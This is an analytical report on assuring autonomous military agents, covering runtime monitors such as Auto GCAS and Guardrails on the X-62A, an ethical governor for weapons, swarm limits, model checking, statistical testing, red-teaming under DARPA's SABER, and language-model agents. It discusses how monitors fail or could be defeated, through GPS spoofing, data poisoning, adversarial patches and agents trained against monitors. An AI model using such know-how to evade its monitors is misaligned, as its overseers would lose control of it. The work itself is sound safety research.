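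According to DefenceTalk, US Air Force F-16s flew into the ground 34 times between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of such fatal crashes, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. Nobody can fly the same sortie again without the system, so counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive.

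Some of this success will not carry over to autonomous agents in combat. Auto GCAS avoids terrain, which is fixed, while an agent in combat faces opponents who move and try to deceive it. The system relies on GPS as well as its terrain map, as AFRL notes, so spoofing is a potential weakness. The designers also required the system not to act if a component it relies on has failed. That is sensible when a pilot can still fly the aircraft, but on an uncrewed aircraft it would leave the agent without a guard just when its sensors had failed. Pilots can also switch the system off, which helped to win their trust, but an agent should not be able to do so.

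A machine with several monitors can also receive conflicting commands. One design that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most urgent danger first. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary, it avoids the ground first and may then cross the boundary. That is usually the right choice on a test range, but along a hostile border the owners might rather lose a drone than let it cross.

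### Learned agents in a fighter

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it with a safety pilot aboard. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used it to test agents that had learned to dogfight, or fight other aircraft at close range. In early simulations the agents beat human pilots five times out of five, but they had not yet learned to follow safety guidelines, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024).

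In December 2022 agents flew the real aircraft, the X-62A, in 12 tests against simulated opponents, AFRL reports. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. In September 2023 the X-62A met an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour (DefenseScoop, 2024). At that speed an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second. Flying reported that the AI kept to all the training rules. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, later rode in the front seat, and the U.S. Air Force says neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

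These flights show that a learned agent can follow rules in a dangerous task after much correction. They provide less evidence about on-board limits, because an agent that follows the rules never tests those limits.

A human pilot did test such limits in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, installed a monitor called Guardrails on the X-62A and had the pilot try to break through it. Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the backup's instead of switching abruptly between them:

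command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e<sup>−βh</sup>.

h measures how much safety margin remains, and β sets how sharply Guardrails responds as that margin shrinks. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot has full control. At the edge of the safe region, h is zero, λ is one, and Guardrails follows only the backup's command, which is a level 180-degree turn.

The pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and descend below a floor of 18,700, but the Guardrails software kept the aircraft between them. In another test, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to bank across a geofence, a boundary drawn on the map, and Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to it. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes. But the aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the software's simple model did not match how the real aircraft responds.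 The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

According to the paper, the guarantee depends on the model, which treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. Singletary also runs a company that sells safety software for robots. Still, a pilot trying to break the limits is a much better test than one trying to respect them. The mathematics does not depend on who issues the commands, so it should also cover a learned agent, though one trained specifically to defeat the monitor would be a harder opponent than a human pilot.

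*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objected that the X-62A did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. More recent flights have addressed the objection about sensors. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights in which agents used data from an infrared sensor. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) identifies the target as a T-38 training jet. According to *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026), the aircraft followed the AI's commands within limits that its users had set. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a human on the loop. The rest of the objection, which covers jamming, deception and opponents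 who are trying to win, is harder to address.

### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech applied the same arrangement to the laws of war. Their "ethical governor" is software between an agent and its weapons that checks every attack the agent proposes and blocks those that break encoded constraints.

The governor first turns data from sensors and maps into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". An attack then has to pass four checks:

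- Confidence that the target is a combatant must exceed a threshold that people set before the mission.
- No active prohibition may apply.
- At least one rule of engagement must require the attack. If none does, the agent holds fire.
- The expected harm to civilians must be acceptable for a target of that importance, which people rate from 1 to 5. The governor searches through the available weapons and release points for the least harmful combination.

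Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in force from one mission to the next, and changing them requires special two-key permission. The rules for a particular mission are stored separately.

In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, and it permitted the attack even though the people in the taxi might die.

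The simulation shows that software can apply such rules quickly and consistently once it has the facts. But the researchers assigned the weapons' effects and the acceptable levels of harm themselves, and accurate target identification, which is most of the difficulty, is by their own account a major assumption of the work.

Critics of autonomous weapons object that two central principles of the law are hard to encode. Distinction requires an attacker to separate combatants from civilians, who lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or mending a pipe, and his movements may look the same on camera. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The governor compares the two with a table, but a person had to rate the convoy 2 rather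 than 4. If the convoy starts to retreat, or turns out to be carrying wounded soldiers, that rating is wrong and nothing in the table corrects it.

Arkin replies that robots should be compared with human soldiers, who also misjudge targets and sometimes commit crimes. He argues in a book that robots that behave more ethically than soldiers are achievable in the future. He also points out that a robot soldier can act only in support of a mission that a person has given it. When the evidence is too weak, the governor is designed to let the agent move closer for a better look before it does anything else.

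This reply is reasonable but limited. The governor can block attacks but never adds any, so fitting it to a weapon that would otherwise fire at every identified enemy should reduce the harm that weapon does. Overall harm may not fall, however, if commanders, reassured by the governor, use such weapons in more places. A simulation with invented numbers cannot show whether a governed robot would do better than a soldier, which would have to be measured.

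The design also depends on who can switch the constraints off. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype that advises operators on their responsibility before a mission, and discusses the consequences of letting operators override the system. An override is useful when the governor wrongly assesses a situation, but it also means that the governor restrains only the agent, not a commander who wants to ignore it.

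### Limits on area, time and target

Cruder limits can reduce harm even if the agent's judgement is poor, because the agent makes fewer judgements. Suppose a weapon circles an area looking for enemy trucks, and one civilian truck an hour passes through every ten square kilometres. A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours will come across about 100 civilian trucks. If it mistakes one in a hundred for an enemy, it will probably attack at least one. A weapon with the same software that searches five square kilometres for half an hour will come across 0.25 civilian trucks on average, which cuts the expected number of mistaken attacks from 1 to 0.0025.

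Restricting the type of target helps in a similar way, if a sensor can recognise the type. The Phalanx classifies approaching objects by their speed and direction, and few civilian objects head towards a warship at a missile's speed. Hellström found in 2012 that the few ground-based robotic systems that fired automatically were used mainly in restricted border areas and at sea, where civilians are relatively scarce.

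These limits protect people only in combination. A landmine covers a tiny area, but it stays armed for years and can be set off by anyone who steps on it. The limits can also become outdated during a mission. A commander may choose an empty valley for a ten-hour search, and refugees may reach it in the sixth hour.

### When contact is lost

Designers have to decide in advance what an agent does when its communications link fails, and an enemy with a jammer can exploit whatever they choose.

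| Default | Benefit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fly home | The owners recover the drone | Jamming ends the mission, and the enemy can follow the drone to its base |
| Circle and wait | The mission can resume | The drone burns fuel and is an easy target |
| Land at once | The drone is no longer a danger in the air | The enemy may capture it |
| Carry on | Jamming does not stop the mission | Nobody can correct a mistake |

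A drone that loses contact with its operator can follow different defaults for different functions. It might go on taking photographs but lose its permission to fire. One way to do this is to make the permission expire unless it is renewed. Suppose it lasts 60 seconds and the operator's console renews it every ten. If jamming cuts the link, the drone can fire for at most another minute, during which it flies three kilometres. This strictly limits how long the drone can act on old orders, but it also lets the enemy disarm the drone by jamming it. A force that expects jamming will therefore be tempted to make the permission last for hours.

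Recall has the opposite problem, because the order must reach the agent while it can still act on it. A missile two seconds from its target can at best steer towards empty ground, and only if its designers gave it that option. The channel must also reject false orders, or an enemy could recall the whole force.

### Swarms

Hellström distinguishes two ways to control many drones. A "mothership" coordinates them centrally, while in a swarm each drone decides for itself what to do. A swarm has no single point of failure, but a monitor installed in one place can't oversee every drone's decisions.

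DARPA's OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) aimed to let small infantry units in cities use swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots. In its last field experiment, at Fort Campbell in Kentucky in November 2021, Raytheon had a single operator direct 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. Nobody can watch 160 drones individually, so the operator's control over each one depended on the software.

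Monitors that each control a single drone can fail when drones fly together. Suppose two drones fly towards the border side by side, each angled slightly towards the other. Each monitor turns its drone away from the border in the shorter direction. Either turn would be safe for a lone drone, but together they steer the drones into each other.

Engineers can solve this problem when every robot's position is available. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory where remote researchers submit code to run a group of small wheeled robots. The laboratory does not verify the code, but a filter changes the robots' commands only as much as needed to prevent collisions. A motion-capture system tracks every robot in the 12-by-14-foot arena. A swarm in combat has to estimate its robots' positions or share them over radio links that an enemy may jam.

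Harm can also add up when every drone obeys its own limit. If each drone may attack only when it expects to kill no more than one civilian, 20 drones attacking in the same street can kill 20 civilians. Designers can prevent this by dividing a limit for the group into limits for its members. For example, if the swarm may fire at most ten missiles, ten drones can each be given permission to fire one. This works without communication, but a permission is wasted if the drone holding it crashes or ends up in the wrong place.

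Designers can divide only totals this neatly. They cannot split up the earlier rule that one drone must always stay over a valley, or a rule that the swarm must leave civilians a way out of a town.

### What a monitor can measure

A monitor can enforce a limit if sensors can measure the relevant quantity and a tested manoeuvre can keep it in range. Such limits can apply to position, height, speed, acceleration, distance from other aircraft, time since launch and the number of shots fired. Engineers are extending the list. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most existing filters guard against collisions and similar local dangers. The paper's monitor also relies on quantities, but ones closer to the purpose of a mission. It checks whether a command still leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep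 within its remaining budget.

No sensor measures whether a person is surrendering, whether an attack justifies the harm it causes, or whether an agent's odd manoeuvre is a mistake or a clever tactic. Designers can replace such questions with something measurable, as the ethical governor does when it uses a list of coordinates to identify the hospitals in an area. If doctors then move their patients into a school, the list no longer shows where all the patients are.

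Even a perfectly enforced limit can fail to serve its purpose. The owners of the surveillance drone probably set their boundary to avoid provoking the neighbouring country. If the drone flies back and forth all night 280 metres from the border, it will never trigger the monitor, but it may still cause the incident they were trying to prevent.

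## Can an agent's behaviour be assured before it is fielded?

Assurance is justified confidence that an agent will behave acceptably in its intended use, and armed forces would like to have it before they field an agent. It requires evidence from both verification and validation. Engineers may be able to verify that a surveillance drone never crosses a border, but they also have to validate that limit by checking that the mission requires the drone to stay on one side. In 2015 Pilling found "no reliable production processes" for autonomous systems and recommended research into how to certify them.

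### Why agents are harder to test than other software

A military agent is harder to test than a payroll program, which receives the kinds of input its programmers expected and whose correct outputs an accountant can work out. The agent works in an open environment, where its camera may pick up a scene that no tester imagined. Even if the testers did imagine it, officers may disagree about the right response, which leaves the testers with no agreed answer to compare with the agent's.

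Interaction between agents multiplies the cases to test, so twenty agents with only ten states each have 10<sup>20</sup> joint states. A computer that checked a billion states every second would need more than 3,000 years, and each additional agent would multiply that time by ten. Many of these states may never occur, but the testers don't know in advance which ones.

If the agent has learned its behaviour, engineers also have no library of plans to read. A neural network's output depends on many numbers adjusted during training, so engineers cannot trace a left turn to a particular line of code. If the agent keeps learning in service, its behaviour gradually moves away from what was tested. Current assurance methods assume that this does not happen, according to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, which describes a research programme on the problem.

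An enemy, meanwhile, will search for whatever cases the testers missed.

### How many missions are enough?

Testing cannot show that failure is impossible, so testers try to show that it is rare. Suppose an agent fails in a proportion p of its missions, and the missions are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next. The probability of n missions without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need a run of successes so long that an agent with failure rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

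(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p.

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, n is 29,956, or about 30,000 missions. The last column of this table assumes ten drones that each fly one mission a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Missions needed without a failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 years |
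| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 820 years |

Even these figures understate the testing needed. Flying ten drones with the same software in the same weather is closer to repeating one test ten times than to running ten independent tests. If one mission fails, the requirement rises from 30,000 missions to about 47,000, assuming the engineers don't fix the fault. In practice they would, and the repaired agent is strictly a new one with no test record. Engineers changed the X-62A's software so often during its test flights that no version flew enough to reveal much about its failure rate.

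A changing enemy also undermines the calculation. Suppose a drone's software misreads a certain pattern on a roof, and the drone meets that pattern by chance in one mission in a million. Thirty thousand test missions have a 97% chance of never including it, and the testers will correctly conclude that failures are rare. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every roof in a town, and the drone will then fail on almost every mission there, even though its software has not changed.

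### Proving what an agent will choose

Model checking uses a program to explore every state a system can reach, instead of counting missions, and to check whether a stated property holds in each one. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) notes that the method is automatic and relatively easy to use, but that the number of states can quickly become too large to search.

BDI agents suit the method because their plans are finite and their beliefs and goals are explicit data. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis, Matt Webster and their colleagues, mostly at the University of Liverpool, have developed it for this kind of agent. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, argue that nobody can prove what an autonomous system will bring about in the real world. The world is continuous and unpredictable, and any model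 of it contains assumptions that even the modellers may overlook. The group therefore changes what it tries to prove. The ideal property would be

□ ¬bad,

where □ means "at all future moments" and ¬ means "not", so that nothing bad ever happens. They check this instead:

□ B ¬bad.

B stands for "the agent believes". An agent with this property never deliberately makes a choice it believes is unsafe, but it may still do something terrible if its beliefs are wrong.

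The group avoids modelling the world by working out from the program which perceptions the agent can receive, then having the model checker try every combination of them. The result therefore holds for any sensor readings. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have about a million combinations, a large but finite number.

Dennis and colleagues also check agents one at a time and combine the results by logical deduction. For twenty agents with ten states each, that would mean examining 200 states instead of 10<sup>20</sup>. However, each proof may depend on an assumption about the other agents. In the earlier example of two drones that must keep a valley under watch, engineers could prove for each drone that the valley stays watched while that drone refuels, provided the other stays. If both leave together, the valley is unwatched even though both proofs are still valid.

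### An uncrewed aircraft and the rules of the air

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, describes the most detailed application to aircraft. Their aircraft existed only in software. A BDI agent called the Executive made the high-level decisions, such as when to taxi, where to fly and when to avoid another aircraft, while a conventional flight control system worked the controls. The Executive received information from seven subsystems, including air traffic control, a fuel gauge, a route planner and a sensor for nearby aircraft. It queried them one at a time, partly to limit the number of states.

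In an earlier study, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues checked a hand-written model of a simpler control system. For the Executive, they used the checker Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which runs the agent's actual code. After each step, AJPF tests whether the property still holds. When two things could happen next, such as an alert arriving or not arriving, it explores one, then goes back and explores the other. If the property fails, AJPF prints the sequence of states that led to the failure.

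Webster and colleagues wrote 23 properties, based on Britain's Rules of the Air and on interviews with experts about good airmanship. One rule requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. Its formal version is

□ (B intruder ⇒ ◇ B emergency-avoid),

where ⇒ means "implies" and ◇ means "at some point, now or later". Whenever the Executive believes that an intruder is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has switched the aircraft to its emergency-avoidance phase.

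This result is much weaker than a proof that the aircraft will turn right in time. The route planner calculates the turn, and Webster and colleagues assume that the planner always finds a safe route, that the flight control system follows it, and that the sensor detects every intruder. The formula also has no deadline, so an agent that reacted after the collision would satisfy it. The team used the same formula for two other rules, including one that requires the commander to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision, because switching phase was the only measure the Executive could take.

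Some of the properties were too obvious to need stating to a human pilot. One required the Executive to stop trying to complete its mission once it believed the mission was complete. Another required it to keep trying until then, even if it had found the mission impossible, though the researchers acknowledged that letting it give up might be preferable. An agent can therefore pass verification even if its owners later regret requiring the property that was checked.

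In September 2012, model checking found a fault that could let the Executive keep an old fuel reading for ever. The Executive received a new reading at three points in a mission but was programmed to delete the old one at only two of them. It could therefore hold two fuel readings at once and approve a route for which the aircraft had too little fuel. Simulated flights had missed the fault because the virtual aircraft always had plenty of fuel. Adding one instruction fixed it. The checker then took almost two hours to cover 365 distinct states and found no further violation of the property being checked.

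Military engineers could adapt another of the 23 properties, under which the Executive never believes it is taxiing unless it believes it has clearance. A similar property for an armed drone would be that it never fires unless it believes it has permission. Proving this would rule out a class of programming errors, but it would not establish that the permission was genuine or that the target was the one the commander meant.

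The difficulty of translating rules into formal terms also limits assurance. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) says that the Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words, that some parts can be read in several ways, and that formalising all of them would be impractical. Webster and colleagues add that deliberately breaking a rule is sometimes the safest course. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) says that checking an agent against such rules is necessary but not sufficient for confidence in autonomous aircraft.

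The technique is still in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends BDI agents partly because AJPF can check the code they will run. The checking happens before the agent runs, so it doesn't slow the agent down. The paper also suggests translating the formal properties into ordinary language, so that people who can't read the mathematics can judge whether those properties are the right ones.

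### Simulation and its gap from reality

The basic method models only the messages an agent receives, so it cannot check rules about distance. To check a rule that aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart, Webster and colleagues had to add a simple model of the airspace. In this model, a single intruder approached head-on, and the Executive turned away when its sensor detected the intruder at 20,000 feet.

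In this model, the two aircraft came no closer than 1,129 feet. In a much more detailed flight simulator, the same manoeuvre brought them within 820 feet. The simple model had the aircraft change direction instantly. When the researchers gave it a realistic rate of turn, the closest distance fell to 929 feet. They then checked the rule for sensor ranges from 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre, and it always held.

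All the figures were above 500 feet, but the first model overestimated the distance by 309 feet. With the same error and a true distance of 400 feet, the checker would have approved a manoeuvre that broke the rule. The comparison was also only between two pieces of software, and a real aircraft can differ from both, as the Guardrails tests on the X-62A showed.

A more realistic model can reduce what a check covers. If the model includes only a sensor that reports "intruder" or "no intruder", the checker can try both reports. In a realistic model of the airspace, the intruder may never approach head-on, so the checker never examines how the agent responds to a head-on approach. Webster and colleagues suggest using several models at different levels of detail.

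Simulation is attractive because it can test many missions quickly. A thousand computers that each simulate a one-hour mission could complete 30,000 missions in 30 hours. However, the resulting failure rate would be for the simulated world, and if the simulator leaves out wind, the rate won't include failures caused by wind. In Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a collection of papers published by a NATO command, Andreas Tolk recommends simulating a system's particular mission before sending it out. This is a good way to find mistakes in a plan, especially since the real machine and its simulated counterpart may run the same algorithms. Simulation works less well for cameras. The same collection notes that engineers still have no fully established standard methods for verifying optical sensors, so they have no agreed way to judge whether a simulated camera fails as a real one would.

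### Testing by attack

Random missions rarely reveal what an enemy could do, so armed forces also use red teams, groups with permission to attack a system as an opponent would. Since 2014, researchers have shown that someone who controls an AI system's input can manipulate its output. They have also corrupted training data, stolen models, and printed patches that hide an object from a classifier. But they have mostly done this under controlled conditions, with full access to the system. DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a programme to build a model red team for battlefield AI, concludes that the operational security risks of such systems "remain largely unknown".

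SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is supposed to reduce that ignorance in 24 months, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). Under the schedule in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the red team spends nine months attacking uncrewed ground vehicles in four exercises, after four months of planning, then repeats the process with drones. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, told the magazine that testers had focused too much on the AI model. An attacker can also alter the surroundings, deceive a sensor, or interfere with data links.

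DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract for the work (Military Aerospace, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). If the 24 months began around then, the drone exercises will last until late 2027. DARPA (2025) told prospective bidders that the exercises would exclude language models and focus on discriminative models, which classify what a sensor detects.

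A successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is harder to interpret because its value as evidence depends on the team's skill, time and equipment. The formula for failure-free missions does not apply to failed attacks, since attackers do not choose their attempts at random. For example, a team that fails fifty times with the same trick provides little more evidence than if it had failed once.

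### Assurance for machines that learn

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme tried to extend mathematical assurance to vehicles with learned components. Its central idea was "continual assurance", in which engineers provisionally assure a system at design time, then monitor it in operation and update their assessment as the system and its surroundings change. In 2005, agent researchers had already called for verification to continue at run time.

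DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports on the first 18 months of work. Boeing and its partners tested a small aircraft as it taxied. The software steered the aircraft around obstacles it detected. When something obscured the camera, the software stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely, a response that works well only on the ground.

Working with the US Army on an off-road vehicle, researchers at HRL Laboratories calculated the circumstances in which a neural network would behave unsafely, then simulated them to confirm that the failures were real. Because this method targets the cases most likely to cause trouble, it can find a fault that thousands of ordinary missions would not reveal. The researchers also produced a component, verified to satisfy certain mathematical properties, that separated the ground from obstacles in laser-scanner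 data. A third group, working with Northrop Grumman, had an undersea vehicle inspect a structure on the seabed without a map. The vehicle used much less time and energy than usual.

DARPA's account of these demonstrations gives neither the number of trials nor the failure rates, and none of the tasks involved an opponent. The programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, said that important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, a later summary, lists a set of publicly released tools, a competition in verifying neural networks and a community of researchers. These are useful for producing assurance, but they do not show that any particular military agent is safe.

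DARPA's *CLARA* (2026) argues that developers usually attach automated reasoning to a finished machine-learning system, and that such "tack-on" safeguards provide weak assurance. The programme aims to build learning and logical reasoning together from small parts, so that engineers can verify the behaviour of the whole system by proof. Its possible uses range from supply chains to the "kill web", a network that links sensors to weapons. The criticism applies more strongly to safeguards that must judge whether a plan makes sense than to runtime monitors that enforce a measurable limit, such as a minimum height. DARPA (2026) expected work to begin on 22 June 2026, so the idea is still largely untested.

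DARPA's *ASIMOV* describes a programme to develop benchmarks for two things most tests ignore, how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. Testers could then at least compare two systems on the same scenarios. But the scores would depend partly on who decided the right answers, and the programme plans to demonstrate its benchmarks only in virtual environments, which differ from reality as other simulations do.

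### Putting the evidence together

No single method covers a whole agent, so engineers combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They start with a main claim, for example that a surveillance drone will not cross the border during a two-hour patrol, and divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
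|---|---|---|
| The agent never chooses a route across the border | Model checking of its plans | Its map is correct |
| If the drone drifts towards the border, the monitor turns it back in time | Mathematical proof and flight tests | Wind stays below 10 m/s and the position error below 300 metres |
| The position error stays below 300 metres | Attacks by a red team with false satellite signals | The enemy's equipment is no better than the red team's |

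The last column is the most useful. Engineers can turn an assumption into another claim and look for evidence, as the third row does for part of the second, or into a restriction, such as a ban on flying in strong wind. If they can do neither, as with the assumption about the enemy's equipment, a commander has to accept the risk knowingly.

A safety case can also look stronger than it is. If each of the three smaller claims has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true may be as low as 85 per cent. The people who write the case often work for the manufacturer and want it accepted, so someone with the opposite incentive should look for flaws in it. Collins Aerospace and its partners in Assured Autonomy set out to write such arguments in a form that a computer can check. This would help to catch missing steps in an argument, but would not reveal a danger that nobody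 wrote down.

### Certify first, or learn in use?

In civil aviation, a regulator must approve an aircraft type before it enters service. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, describe certification as a process that includes verifying a system against essential requirements set by a regulator. Webster and colleagues describe a deadlock in applying this process to autonomous aircraft, in which manufacturers want to know the rules before they invest, while regulators hesitate to write rules for aircraft that nobody yet operates routinely. Costello and Xu, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, find no clear path for certifying a vehicle to make decisions now reserved for qualified pilots. They offer a preliminary method for one such decision, choosing a landing site.

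Supporters of certification before use can cite faults like the Executive's fuel error, which the checker found in under six minutes without endangering anyone. Bastian similarly says that ground vehicles need thorough red-teaming before the Army deploys them in its formations. The Patriot system shows the danger of relying on experience in the field instead, because the lesson the Army drew from using its automatic mode in 1991 was wrong for the 2003 war.

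The opposing view is that limited use under continuous monitoring is the only way to learn how an agent really behaves. Its best evidence is the history of aviation, since regulations for crewed aircraft grew out of more than a century of flying. Testers also tend to overlook what they take for granted, as the Liverpool team did when it gave its virtual aircraft plenty of fuel. The Defense Science Board found that troops used early drones in ways the engineers had not foreseen. But this evidence comes mostly from machines with a pilot or a remote operator who could take over. Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches on similar military agents.

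The choice should depend mainly on how much harm a failure would do. Suppose an army wants drones to carry supplies to an empty field. After about 300 deliveries without a failure, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 100 will fail, and losing a crate during the trial would be tolerable. It could then allow longer routes or worse weather, restarting the count for each. The same record would be inadequate for a weapon used near civilians, because the army would be learning from failures that killed people. Monitored use also requires someone who can notice each failure and stop the agent, and a subtly wrong intelligence report is much harder to notice than a missing crate.

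DARPA's current work with F-16s applies the monitored approach to a dangerous task. DARPA has fitted the aircraft with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control, and plans to move on to several aircraft flying together. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme, said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform in real war and how far anyone can trust it. Flights with a pilot aboard can answer some of these questions, such as how an agent handles a noisy sensor. They are less likely to reveal how it handles deception, because an enemy who has found a weakness has good reason to save it for an important battle.

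## What changes when the agent is built on a language model?

Programmers write a BDI agent's plans in advance, so engineers can check them before the agent runs, whereas a language-model agent composes its plans as it runs. It uses a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Ordinary software around the model gives it a goal, a list of tools and a record of events so far. The model writes the next step, the software carries it out and adds the result to the record, and the cycle repeats until the model writes that the task is finished.

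### Military uses in 2026

The use closest to combat is Agent Network, which the US Department of War launched in June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

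One of its main contractors is Palantir, whose Maven Smart System gives an idea of such options. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes image-recognition software that draws a yellow box around a possible target in live video. The user can select the target and compare nearby weapons by criteria such as time to strike. In 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command also used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven in the 2026 war with Iran.

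Army Cyber Command supervises its agents more closely. A task force it set up in April has designed a cyber protection team made up of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The agents practise in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, while people check their work and retrain them. Over time, the command lets them into the Army's real network and loosens their limits. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that none had yet strayed. That record is hard to assess without a count of the tasks the agents had done.

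Most of the Pentagon's agents do office work on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO (2026), put their number at "hundreds of thousands" by late June, up from about 103,000 in April. Staff can build agents that write after-action reports, turn images into memos or analyse financial data (DefenseScoop, 2026). The platform began with Google's Gemini, and in August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok for sensitive but unclassified work (Vincent, 2026). Harper adds that officials plan to put such models on secret and top-secret networks too. Claude is not on the platform because Anthropic wanted contracts to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and uses connected with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose.

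Nobody seems to have a firm overview of all this. One official said that 1.7 million people had ever used the platform, but two days later Graham (2026) was published under the headline *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The two figures are hard to reconcile, though they may cover different groups. A defence intelligence official quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge, and thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

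### Plans that nobody wrote beforehand

Language-model agents share some features with earlier AI programs. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, divide them into parts that perceive, reason, act and learn, and note that older designs such as the symbolic program Soar had a similar structure. Early planning programs such as STRIPS could already work out a series of steps to reach a goal.

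The biggest change is in the kind of order an agent can accept. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, imagines a commander who says mid-operation that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks, and asks which one. A language-model agent could search all available sensor data and find that three cameras had picked up a little blue, the colour of the hostage's clothes. An older agent could do this only if its programmers had anticipated the question. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered $100 million in prizes for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

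Plain language is also vague. Suppose an officer tells the surveillance drone to photograph three bridges and return before the weather turns. A BDI agent would need a specific wind speed at which to turn back, which an engineer could check. The language model has to interpret "turns", and its interpretation may change between take-off and the second bridge.

Model checking also loses much of its value, because there is no finite library of plans to explore. The list of actions may not be finite either. If one of the agent's tools runs computer code, the agent can do anything that a program on that computer could do. The model also calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same order can produce different plans.

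### Instructions planted in the data

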